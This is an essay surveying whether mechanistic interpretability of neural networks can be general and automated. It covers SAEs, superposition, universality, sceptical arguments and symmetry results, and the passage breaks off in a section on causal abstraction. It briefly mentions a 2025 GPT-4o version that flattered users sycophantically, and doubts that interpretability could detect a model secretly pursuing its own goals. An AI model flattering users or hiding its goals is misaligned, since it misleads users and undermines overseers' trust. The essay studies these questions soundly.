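# Whether neural network internals admit general, automated interpretability methods

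## The parts of a neural network and what it means to explain them

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts these numbers during training, but they don't write the resulting computation and mostly don't know what it is, although they can inspect every number in it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that examines this computation directly. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the work to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

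Researchers disagree about how far such work can go. Developers keep training new networks, so an explanation is of limited use if it holds for only one network or if an expert has to produce and check it by hand. It therefore matters whether interpretability methods can be general and automated. Both words have several meanings, and the answer may depend on which meanings are used.

### One input through a transformer

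Most current research concerns the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example phrase "A scared, winged creature". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a learned table, a step called embedding. Each token then has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. This vector may be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. At the last token, the model has to predict what comes next, presumably a verb.

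The vector for "creature" starts out with information about that word alone. Attention heads add information from earlier words. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, mixes information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. One head might add information about "winged" to the vector for "creature". Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a head's choice of where to take information from is separable from its computation of what information to move, so researchers can study them one at a time.

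After the attention heads comes a feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give its standard form:

output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the residual stream at one position, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. A neuron measures how far h points in one direction, and its activation sets how much of another vector the layer adds to the stream. For example, if attention heads have brought "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, MLP neurons can combine the two into a representation of the landmark.

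Many newer models use a gated MLP, in which a neuron's activation is a product, σ(g) × u, where g and u measure the input along two different learned directions. The activation is large and positive when g and u are both large and positive, and large and negative when g is positive and u is negative. Because these are different conditions on the input, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each neuron as two units, one per sign, called neuron poles.

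After the last layer, the unembedding converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving aside some rescaling between layers, that final vector is a plain sum:

final vector = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

We can therefore ask how much a given head or layer contributed. But each layer computes its contribution from the running total, so removing an early term also changes the later ones.

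### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often taken to be a direction in the space of activations. For example, one direction in the residual stream of a chat model corresponds to refusing a request. Researchers can add it to make the model refuse, or subtract it to make the model comply. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predicts the presence of a concept and that the feature has a causal effect on behaviour associated with that concept. They also warn that the refusal direction may be only one of several structures through which a model represents refusal. Features have no agreed formal definition, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), even though the field's most popular tools search for them.

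A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that is said to carry out one behaviour. The best-studied example is the induction circuit, which has two attention heads. One head records, at each position, which token came just before. The other, the induction head, uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a text mentions "Anna Kowalski" and later "Anna", the circuit makes "Kowalski" a more likely prediction for what comes next.

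Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means switching off or replacing a part and seeing what changes. They might set the induction head's output to zero and check whether the model still completes "Anna" correctly. If the model fails, the head was necessary. If it still succeeds, the head may be irrelevant, or another part may do the same job. Ablation is one way to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes.

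Neurons and heads are the parts that engineers built in. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train in order to find other parts. It rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions:

z = σ(W_in h + b), ĥ = W_out z

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The squared error keeps the reconstruction ĥ close to h, while the penalty on z pushes most of its entries to zero. Researchers then look at the inputs on which an entry is active and try to say what those inputs have in common. For example, one entry might be active on tokens that start with the letter S.

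Even this simple case can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe how an entry of that sort may stay inactive on the word "short" because a more specific entry for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. The reconstruction can also lose a lot of information. In an experiment cited by Sharkey and colleagues, replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million entries reduced its predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

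A transcoder is built like an SAE but is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only redescribes a set of activations. A single transcoder entry might detect "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" in the input and add a representation of the landmark to the output.

Different methods can give different explanations of the same network, which is called method dependence. For example, an explanation of a layer in terms of neurons may differ from one in terms of SAE entries. Identifiability is the related question of whether the evidence a method's criteria allow determines exactly one explanation. It can be defined precisely for SAEs. Suppose a true dictionary D* and true coefficients z* generated the activations h, so that h = D*z* plus noise. The SAE is identifiable if training recovers D* and z*, up to the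 order and scale of the entries.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers look beyond individual neurons because of polysemanticity, the observation that one neuron can respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to both cats and cars. But a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things could represent a single concept that people have no name for.

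According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Each neuron then helps represent many features. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d exactly perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, and the interference between features does little harm if only a few are active at a time.

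A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose an MLP layer computes the product of two quantities, x and y. It can use the identity xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², with some neurons together computing the first square and the rest computing the second. A neuron that helps to compute (x + y)² is active when x is large and also when y is large, so a researcher who varied one quantity at a time would call it polysemantic. But the layer has only two quantities to represent and plenty of neurons, so there is no superposition.

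Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and co-workers that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are no more features than neurons. They add that methods like SAEs can recover interpretable features where there is no superposition. Finding interpretable features with an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network uses superposition.

### Four meanings of "general"

An explanation can be general in the sense that it holds across different inputs. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, researchers identified a circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined what happens when the prompt format changes. The model reused every component of the circuit and only added some connections. The original account of what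 those components did generalised less well, because the model also succeeded on prompts where the published algorithm should have failed. The study traced this success to an additional mechanism.

Generality across seeds concerns networks that share their design and training data and differ only in the seed, the random starting point of the training run. Even for these networks, "the same circuit" needs a careful definition. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposed five respects in which parts of two networks might correspond: their function, their position, when they appear in training, their relations to other parts, and the region of weight space they occupy.

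He tested two of these, timing and position, on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. In nearly all cases these heads emerged after roughly a thousand training steps, but their position varied considerably more. A claim about when these heads form would therefore generalize across seeds more reliably than a claim about where they are in the network.

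Networks may also differ in architecture and size. Universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks form similar features and circuits, usually refers to similarity across these differences. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which networks converge on similar algorithms, from a strong version, in which their internal representations converge. They consider the weak version better supported. If only the weak version holds, even a complete account of one model may not apply to the next.

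The last kind of generality is across behaviours. A method that explains how a model completes a name may not explain how it writes a proof. Most current methods for finding circuits trace the computation behind a single token, and Barez and colleagues report that behaviours that span many tokens remain hard to summarise this way.

A method can transfer to a new network, meaning that the same procedure works there, even if the finding does not transfer because the new network lacks the same circuit or feature. Trott, for example, measured the average share of attention that a head gives to the preceding token. He could compute this for every head in every model, but that did not settle whether the heads with high scores would be in the same place in each model.

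Some interpretability methods are hard to extend from one part of a network to another. Elhage and colleagues developed their analysis on small transformers without MLP layers, and reported much less success with MLPs. Sharkey and colleagues say there is also no obvious way to extend SAEs to features spread over several attention heads.

### Four stages that a machine might take over

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into components, describing what each one does, and validating the descriptions. A slightly different division is more useful for automation.

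Running the analysis is the most mechanical stage. Once a researcher has chosen a network, a dataset and a method, software can train the SAE, collect the activations or perform thousands of ablations without further help.

To describe the result in words, people used to read the inputs on which a unit was most active and guess what those inputs had in common. A language model can now do the same and write the description.

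Before either of these, someone has to decide which behaviour to study and assemble examples of it, since many methods for finding circuits define a behaviour as a set of prompts. They also have to decide what units to break the network into, which is far from settled. SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to be useful units, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as SAEs. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) instead breaks neurons down from their weights alone, without running any text through the model. An interpretability agent may also take over some of these choices. Such an agent is a language model that forms hypotheses about a network, runs experiments on it and reports an explanation.

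The remaining stage is judging whether the explanation is right. Part of this is easy to automate. For example, a program can compute an explanation score, which measures how well a description predicts when, or how strongly, a unit is active. But what a good score shows depends on the test. Barez and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a transcoder that spans several layers. When they copied the attention patterns from the original run and added correction terms for the remaining error, the substitute matched the original exactly on the prompt being studied. When they relied on the transcoder's reconstructions alone, the two models agreed on the most likely next token for only about half of the prompts. A program can compute both results, but judging the explanation also requires deciding which one to rely on.

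## The sceptical argument and who makes it

Some researchers doubt that interpretability will ever have methods that are both general and automated. They have different reasons, and few of them state the whole case, but the reasons fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. A network's own units, such as neurons, are polysemantic, so nobody can tell what the network computes by reading them directly.
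2. Any substitute units, such as SAE entries, come from a particular method, and methods disagree.
3. A finding in one network gives no warrant for expecting the same finding in the next.
4. Deciding whether an explanation is right takes human judgement.

The conclusion is that no general, automated method for explaining neural networks is to be had.

### What each half of the conclusion needs

The conclusion is that no method is general and no method is automated. Premise 3 alone does not establish the claim about generality, because a method can transfer between networks even when its findings do not. For example, if every neuron in every network responded to one recognisable thing, researchers could read any two networks in the same way, even if the two had no neurons in common.

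The sceptic therefore needs the first three premises together to rule out a general method. Researchers have to pick some method of finding other units because neurons are hard to read. Their choice matters because methods disagree. And because findings don't carry over between networks, a method that gave the right answer in one may give a wrong answer in another. If all methods agreed, for example, a general method would still be possible, since researchers could use whichever needed the least compute.

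The claim about automation depends on premise 4, but doesn't follow from it alone either. An engineer uses judgement when she checks a thermometer design against a reference, and a factory can then make a million thermometers without her. Similarly, people could check a method on a few networks and let software apply it to the rest. The need for human judgement prevents automation only if it recurs with each new network, which depends on premise 3.

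The sceptic's appeal to "human judgement" also has to be a claim that people must look at the individual explanations, and that no machine can do this well enough in their place. If a person only chooses a test and a program then applies it to millions of neurons, most of us would call the process automated.

### Impossible, unlikely or not worth the cost

A sceptic might think that general, automated interpretability is impossible in principle, unlikely in practice, or not worth the effort. These views call for different evidence. A proof could establish impossibility, and one working method would refute it. The field's track record bears on whether success is likely. Whether the work is worth the effort depends on what the same people could do instead, so a method might work well and still not be worth developing.

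Few named authors defend the impossibility claim. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists it first among six sceptical positions he says he often encounters. Some people believe that quality and interpretability conflict, so the best models will always be opaque. Others believe that faithful explanations grow with the system until they are too complex to be useful.

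Potts, who works on interpretability himself, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He argues that they should therefore be easier to understand than living things, and that biologists are not discouraged. He is right that researchers have good access to networks, since they can record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. But this doesn't answer the worry about complexity, because complete access to a system doesn't guarantee that a short and accurate account of it exists. Potts allows that current approaches may fail and treats the objection as a reason to look for better ones.

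In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is unlikely to succeed. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following each molecule. Their main argument is that a model's behaviour is hard to compress into an explanation a person can work with. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation may have to fit in a paragraph. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation also leaves out the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often the dangerous ones.

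This argument seems strong against an explanation that is both complete and short enough to hold in mind, but it is weaker against partial explanations. Someone who wants to know why a model refused one request doesn't need an account of everything else the model can do.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite earlier interpretability studies. In one, researchers looked for the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, and found a clear pattern that disappeared when they switched to another dataset. In another, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that were involved in a single task, and those parts performed worse after a slight change in the task's format. The BERT study shows that a convincing explanation can be wrong, and the Chinchilla study shows how much human work a partial explanation once took. Both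 are a few years old, so they don't settle whether newer and more automated methods do better.

The two authors favour studying the inside of networks through representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model's behaviour. Their argument does not rule out a general, automated method of this kind. They object to attempts to build up an understanding from neurons and circuits. They name no result that would change their minds about this work, but say the attention it receives should depend on its track record. For now, they would reduce its funding and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

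### How much of a model an explanation has to cover

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt expressed a more quantitative version of this doubt in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 debate on the forum LessWrong with Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability. They thought the field was a reasonable bet for some resources, but that its explanations fell far short of what it would need.

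Their measure starts from a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. Researchers replace part of the model with something that does only what the explanation describes, and see how much performance survives:

share explained = (L₀ − L_E) / (L₀ − L_M)

Here L_M is the loss of the intact model, L_E is the loss when the explanation replaces the part, and L₀ is the loss under a crude baseline, such as fixing the part's output at its average value. A share of 1 means the explanation does as well as the original part.

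The sceptics estimated that replacing induction heads with a short program that does only induction would recover perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the loss. They concluded that induction heads don't exist, in the sense of heads that are well explained by induction. Nanda accepted that the heads do other things, but he thought that finding any such structure was evidence against the view that a model's internals are an incomprehensible mess.

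His best example of a well-explained part was an attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying by making the model less likely to repeat certain earlier tokens. Restricting the head to roughly this behaviour kept 77 per cent of its effect, and restricting it to a more specific explanation of that behaviour kept 30 to 40 per cent.

The sceptics wanted explanations of large models to score something like 99 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that a crude baseline has a loss of 7.0, a strong model 2.0 and a weaker model 2.1. The weaker model then achieves (7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0), or 98 per cent, of the strong model's improvement over the baseline. An explanation that scores 90 per cent might therefore cover only what the weaker model can also do, and leave out everything that makes the stronger one worth worrying about. By the sceptics' rough calculation, a score below 98 per cent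 was enough to reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5.

Nanda found this compelling but had two replies. First, the important differences between the two models may come from a few places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, and researchers could study those places directly. Second, replacing one part puts the rest of the model in an unfamiliar state, so the experiment itself may cause some of the lost performance. The sceptics saw no reason to blame the experiment when the explanation might be wrong. The measure can't settle this because it shows only how much is unexplained, not what the unexplained part contains.

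Nanda and the sceptics did agree on some tests. Nanda said that he would be "notably less optimistic" if he became convinced that explanations had to reach 99 per cent. The sceptics suggested taking a task that only large models can do, and finding an explanation that recovers 80 per cent of the gap between a small model and a large one. They expected Nanda to fail, but thought that one of his reasons for optimism depended on the result. They also said they would be "shocked and very impressed" by a successful explanation of why a model hallucinates, why it refuses a request or why a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its safety training) works. An explanation of refusal would have to support strong predictions, for example by letting researchers construct innocent-looking prompts that the model reliably refuses. The refusal direction described earlier lets researchers control refusal,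 but it would meet this standard only if it also yielded such predictions.

The sceptics also had an objection that a high score would not have answered. They thought that even if researchers translated a whole model into a program in which every line made sense, its parts might still interact in ways nobody had foreseen. They therefore doubted that mechanistic interpretability could provide strong evidence that a model was not secretly pursuing its own goals.

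### Whether the work is worth doing

Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, mainly argues that interpretability research is not worth the effort for people who want to make AI safer. He says that for almost any practical goal, it is probably better to do without interpretability. If a laboratory announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, he would expect ordinary prompting to have contributed more to the discovery than interpretability. He was also worried about how many young researchers were choosing the field. At the end of one training programme in 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability.

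Some of his objections do concern feasibility. One is that "feature" lacks a definition. Another is that superposition makes it insufficient to check neurons one by one, while checking every set of neurons or every direction would take far too much computation. The computational objection applies to exhaustive search, which SAEs avoid, although choosing an SAE raises the problem that methods disagree.

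Segerie also notes that researchers had already built tools that automatically label the neurons of image models, but he thinks these tools had changed very little about how anyone makes such models safer. Here he grants that a machine can write the descriptions but questions what they are useful for, so someone could accept this objection and still reject all four premises.

Segerie said at the outset that he had erred towards making his claims too strong, and he has since changed his mind about some of them. SAEs worked better than he had expected, so he now considers progress more feasible. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal outside toy models. It would apparently take such an example to change his mind about whether the research is worth the effort.

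The other five sceptical positions in Potts's catalogue are that analysis is overrated, that interpretability is merely analysis, that it has not improved models, that any improvements it brings will not last, and that it has not helped with safety. The worry that improvements will not last comes from "The Bitter Lesson", where Rich Sutton argues that simple methods that scale up eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge.

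Potts answers most of these with examples. He says that the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of some alternatives to the transformer, and that careful study of how transformers represent the position of a word helped make today's long inputs possible. He counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability, which makes it easy to show that interpretability has been useful. But examples of informal analysis give less support to the idea that a general, automated method is coming, since such analysis depends on the people doing it.

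Potts largely agrees with the sceptics about safety. In 2025 a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes without looking for circuits, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. Potts says he would have been convinced of interpretability's value for safety if it had played a meaningful role here. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

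In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues also acknowledge the concern about practical impact. They think the field mainly lacks the right criteria for evaluating its work, and propose judging findings by whether they enable decisions outside interpretability research. Others have proposed abandoning ambitious reverse engineering and pursuing measurable progress on safety-related tasks instead. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises this change.

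### The case for features, circuits and universality

The best-known statement of the opposing case is older than all of these criticisms. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
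2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called its claims about neural networks speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

After studying individual neurons for thousands of hours, they believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction in activation space, was understandable. Their most thorough example was a family of neurons that detect curves. They generated images that strongly activated these neurons, looked at photographs that did the same, and drew artificial curves at different angles. They then worked out a curve-detecting procedure from the weights. When they set the weights of new neurons by hand to follow that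 procedure, the neurons behaved much like the originals.

Olah and colleagues did not claim that all neurons were like this. They said polysemantic neurons significantly limited what they could work out, so they accepted much of the sceptic's premise 1. In one circuit, the network formed a clean car detector and then mixed its signal into later neurons that mostly detected dogs. This gave Olah and colleagues some hope that researchers could undo the mixing. They suggested "unfolding" a network into pure features, which is roughly what SAEs later attempted.

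Olah and colleagues addressed the problem of judgement by making small, falsifiable claims. If you understand a circuit, you should be able to predict what happens when you edit its weights. A program can check such a prediction without judging whether the explanation is satisfying. But people still had to come up with the predictions, and each one concerned a tiny part of the network. They hoped that enough small results would eventually add up to an account of the whole model's behaviour.

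"Zoom In" had less evidence for universality than for its other claims, and called that evidence anecdotal. Curve detectors appeared in several image models with different designs, and so did neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. The paper also explained that a strong correlation between neurons in two networks doesn't show that they represent the same feature, because a neuron that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies would often be active on the same photographs.

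"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" says that if universality turned out to be false, this "wouldn't be completely fatal" to research on circuits, but it would change what research makes sense. If universality were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it for every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. There may also be cases in between, where some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others from scratch. Developers have gone on replacing their models, so if universality is mostly false, the research would have to keep starting again.

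### Do networks contain their own explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a philosophical reason for optimism. A network that performs well on new data must have picked up some structure in its training data. They argue that the internal computation that uses this structure is already an implicit explanation of what the network does. They call the idealised version of this explanation the ur-explanation, and think the job of interpretability is to extract it.

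This lets them distinguish faithfulness to a network's outputs from faithfulness to the steps that produce them. Two programs can sort lists by different procedures and always give the same result. A description of one would correctly predict the other's output but be wrong about how the other works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to match the steps as well. An explanation of this kind predicts intermediate values sᵢ at each layer i, and it is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that sᵢ is close to the network's actual activations xᵢ at every layer.

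If the thesis is right, there is a fact that makes each method right or wrong, even when methods disagree. But a complete copy of the network perfectly satisfies the thesis's definition of an explanation, since its activations match at every layer, and nobody would learn anything from it. It is therefore trivial that a network contains an explanation in this sense. The important question is whether it contains a much shorter one that people can understand.

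The paper argues that a shorter description is possible because a network that generalises has learned regularities, and regularities allow a shorter description. It accepts that some networks may instead have memorised answers or learned a collection of faulty rules of thumb, and that their internals would then explain little of interest. It also points out that a short description may be no easier to understand. A compressed file, for example, is shorter than the original but harder to read.

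The thesis therefore also needs an assumption about what people can understand. Some concepts that a machine uses and humans do not yet understand may become understandable with effort or a good translation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ones that never could "alien concepts". If these play a large part in a network's computation, the project of interpretability may be fundamentally flawed. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that alien concepts do not play such a large part. The strong form holds that people could in principle understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and the weak form holds that they could understand most of it.

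The paper offers no argument for the principle and leaves its proof or refutation to others. It says that researchers in mechanistic interpretability should consider changing their focus if someone disproves the weak form or gives a sufficiently convincing argument against it.

They also concede to the sceptics that no general algorithm can find the best explanation for every model, dataset and purpose. Any method has to rest on assumptions about what it is meant to find. SAEs, for instance, are built on the assumption that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. What counts as a good explanation also depends on its use. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise account than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

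This does not establish the sceptical conclusion. Even if no method is best for every purpose, one might be good enough for a particular purpose on most of the networks people actually build. Once someone has chosen the purpose and the required precision, the later steps might not need a person.

The thesis also implies little about transfer between networks. Each network has its own activations, so the definition doesn't imply that an explanation of one will fit another. The definition alone also doesn't guarantee that a network has only one ur-explanation. A footnote asserts that there is only one, but the cross-reference to the supporting argument is broken in the published version. If a network had several equally faithful and short explanations, two methods could produce different ones without either being wrong.

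## Mathematical results on whether one correct explanation exists

Some mathematical results show that common tests can't pick out a single explanation of a network, and others show that finding the best explanation may take far too long. But researchers have also used an explanation of a network to prove something about it.

### Rotating the residual stream

The simplest ambiguity concerns the coordinates of the residual stream. Suppose an engineer replaces every residual vector h with Qh, where Q is an orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, and its transpose undoes it, so QᵀQ = I. To compensate, the engineer also changes the weights of each MLP layer:

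h′ = Qh, W₁′ = W₁Qᵀ, W₂′ = QW₂, b₂′ = Qb₂

The neurons then receive exactly the same input as before:

W₁′h′ + b₁ = W₁QᵀQh + b₁ = W₁h + b₁

Their activations therefore stay the same, and the layer's output becomes Q times the old output. After the layer adds this output to the stream, the stream is a rotated copy of the original. Attention heads allow the same change, and the unembedding undoes the rotation, so the new network computes the same function as the old one.

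For example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and contains (1, 0), and a neuron's input weights are also (1, 0), so the neuron's input is the first coordinate, 1. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into about (0.71, 0.71), and the neuron's input is still 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1. A researcher who looked at the coordinates one by one would see different numbers, although the model's behaviour had not changed. A coordinate of the residual stream therefore means nothing by itself. The rotation preserves lengths and angles, so researchers can still ask whether one layer writes in the direction that another layer reads.

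*ARO* (2026) explains that a rotation Q leaves the computation exactly the same only if the embeddings, all the layers and the output head share it. In a numerical check, *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) found that a compensated rotation preserved the computation to within about 10⁻¹⁴, while an uncompensated one changed the function.

Normalisation, the rescaling between layers, can break rotational symmetry. A common version called RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which a rotation doesn't change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. According to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), a separate learned scale for each coordinate also breaks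 the symmetry.

The rotational symmetry holds for the function a network computes, but training may break it. Adam, the most common training algorithm, adjusts its step size separately for each parameter, so it doesn't treat all rotations of a network alike. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* notes that some coordinates of the residual stream become special, and that researchers attribute this to Adam. A particular coordinate may therefore be meaningful, but showing this requires more evidence than the coordinate's existence. The symmetry also matters when comparing networks, since *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that networks trained from different seeds differ largely by a rotation.

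### Why MLP neurons are different

MLP neurons don't have this freedom because the nonlinear function σ acts on each of them separately. To rotate the neurons' inputs z by a matrix R and compensate afterwards, an engineer would need σ(Rz) = Rσ(z). Take the σ that replaces negative numbers with zero, let z = (1, −1), and let R be a rotation by 45 degrees:

σ(Rz) = σ(1.41, 0) = (1.41, 0)

Rσ(z) = R(1, 0) = (0.71, 0.71)

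The two results differ, so no change to the later weights will repair the network for all inputs.

An engineer can still reorder the neurons without changing what the network computes, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses this fact in constructing a disguised transformer. With this σ, the engineer can also double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. In a gated MLP, the engineer can flip the signs of u and the outgoing weights together, so the choice of which pole of a neuron counts as positive is arbitrary. None of these changes mixes one neuron with another.

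Researchers say that neurons form a privileged basis, which answers the objection that they are an arbitrary choice of axes. But this doesn't show that each neuron stands for one thing. A network could still spread a concept over hundreds of neurons, and the sceptic's first premise is that networks do so. Researchers have to examine neurons to find out whether this premise is true.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

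Even when researchers agree on the parts, more than one set of parts may explain a behaviour. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example made of logic gates. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network with inputs x₁ and x₂ has six components and combines all of them with ⊕:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

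Two equal values cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂. If a researcher accepts any subset of components that gives the right output on all four possible inputs, 16 of the 64 subsets pass. Five of these contain no smaller subset that also passes: {v₁}, {v₂, v₄}, {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄} and {v₃, v₅}. These five circuits use two algorithms. The first circuit copies x₂, while the other four compute x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂), which equals x₂.

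Removing v₆ from this network changes nothing, but removing any one of the other five components breaks the output, either because its partner is no longer cancelled or because x₂ is missing. A researcher who ablated components one at a time would therefore stop at a five-component circuit, although v₁ alone is enough.

Being the smallest answer does not make {v₁} obviously the best, because the network computes all six components. The fullest account of the network is that five of them add up to x₂ with a lot of cancellation. The ambiguity comes from looking for a small sufficient subset when the network contains several.

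There is a further ambiguity, because one circuit can fit more than one algorithm. Consider a tiny network that computes x ⊕ y with two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x + y), h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

The output counts as "yes" if it is above ½. On one account, h₁ counts how many inputs are 1, and the network subtracts 2 if both are. On another, h₁ means "x or y", h₂ means "x and y", and the network answers yes if the first is true and the second is false. A researcher can test these accounts by copying the value of one neuron from a run on another input. There are three possible values of h₁ and two of h₂, and both accounts correctly predict the answer for all six combinations. The disagreement here is mild, since "x or y" is a coarser way of saying that the count is at least 1. But the researcher can't determine which description to report from this test alone.

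Méloux and co-workers studied both ambiguities in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), they trained small networks on toy tasks so that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits usually reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit usually had several valid interpretations. The field's commonly used criteria therefore did not identify a unique explanation for these networks.

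Such networks are small enough to search completely, but they may not resemble language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examined the same concern in pre-trained language models from three families, answering questions in ordinary language. Researchers often show that a particular group of neurons causes an answer, and the paper tested every subset of such a group to see whether other subsets would work as well. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

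This makes non-uniqueness a matter of degree. When a model is confident, a group of neurons that accounts for its answer is more likely to be the only subset that does. However, the result covers only subsets of one group, so a completely different set of neurons elsewhere in the model might also be sufficient.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any circuit that correctly predicts the effects of interventions can be used to change the logic-gate network's output. But the choice of circuit matters for finding out whether the network ever uses x₁, because {v₁} suggests that it doesn't and {v₂, v₄} suggests that it does.

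### When any algorithm fits any network

One possible response is to use a stricter test, and causal abstraction is a popular framework for this. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate steps, finds the part of the network that is supposed to hold each step, and checks whether changing that part has the effect the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use the same name-completion task as the earlier example with Mary and John. For example, "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". Their proposed algorithm determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses that to pick the answer. To test it, they run the model on this sentence and on one with the other order, then copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds the order from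 one run to the other. If the algorithm is right, the model should then give the other name. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the model does what the algorithm predicts.

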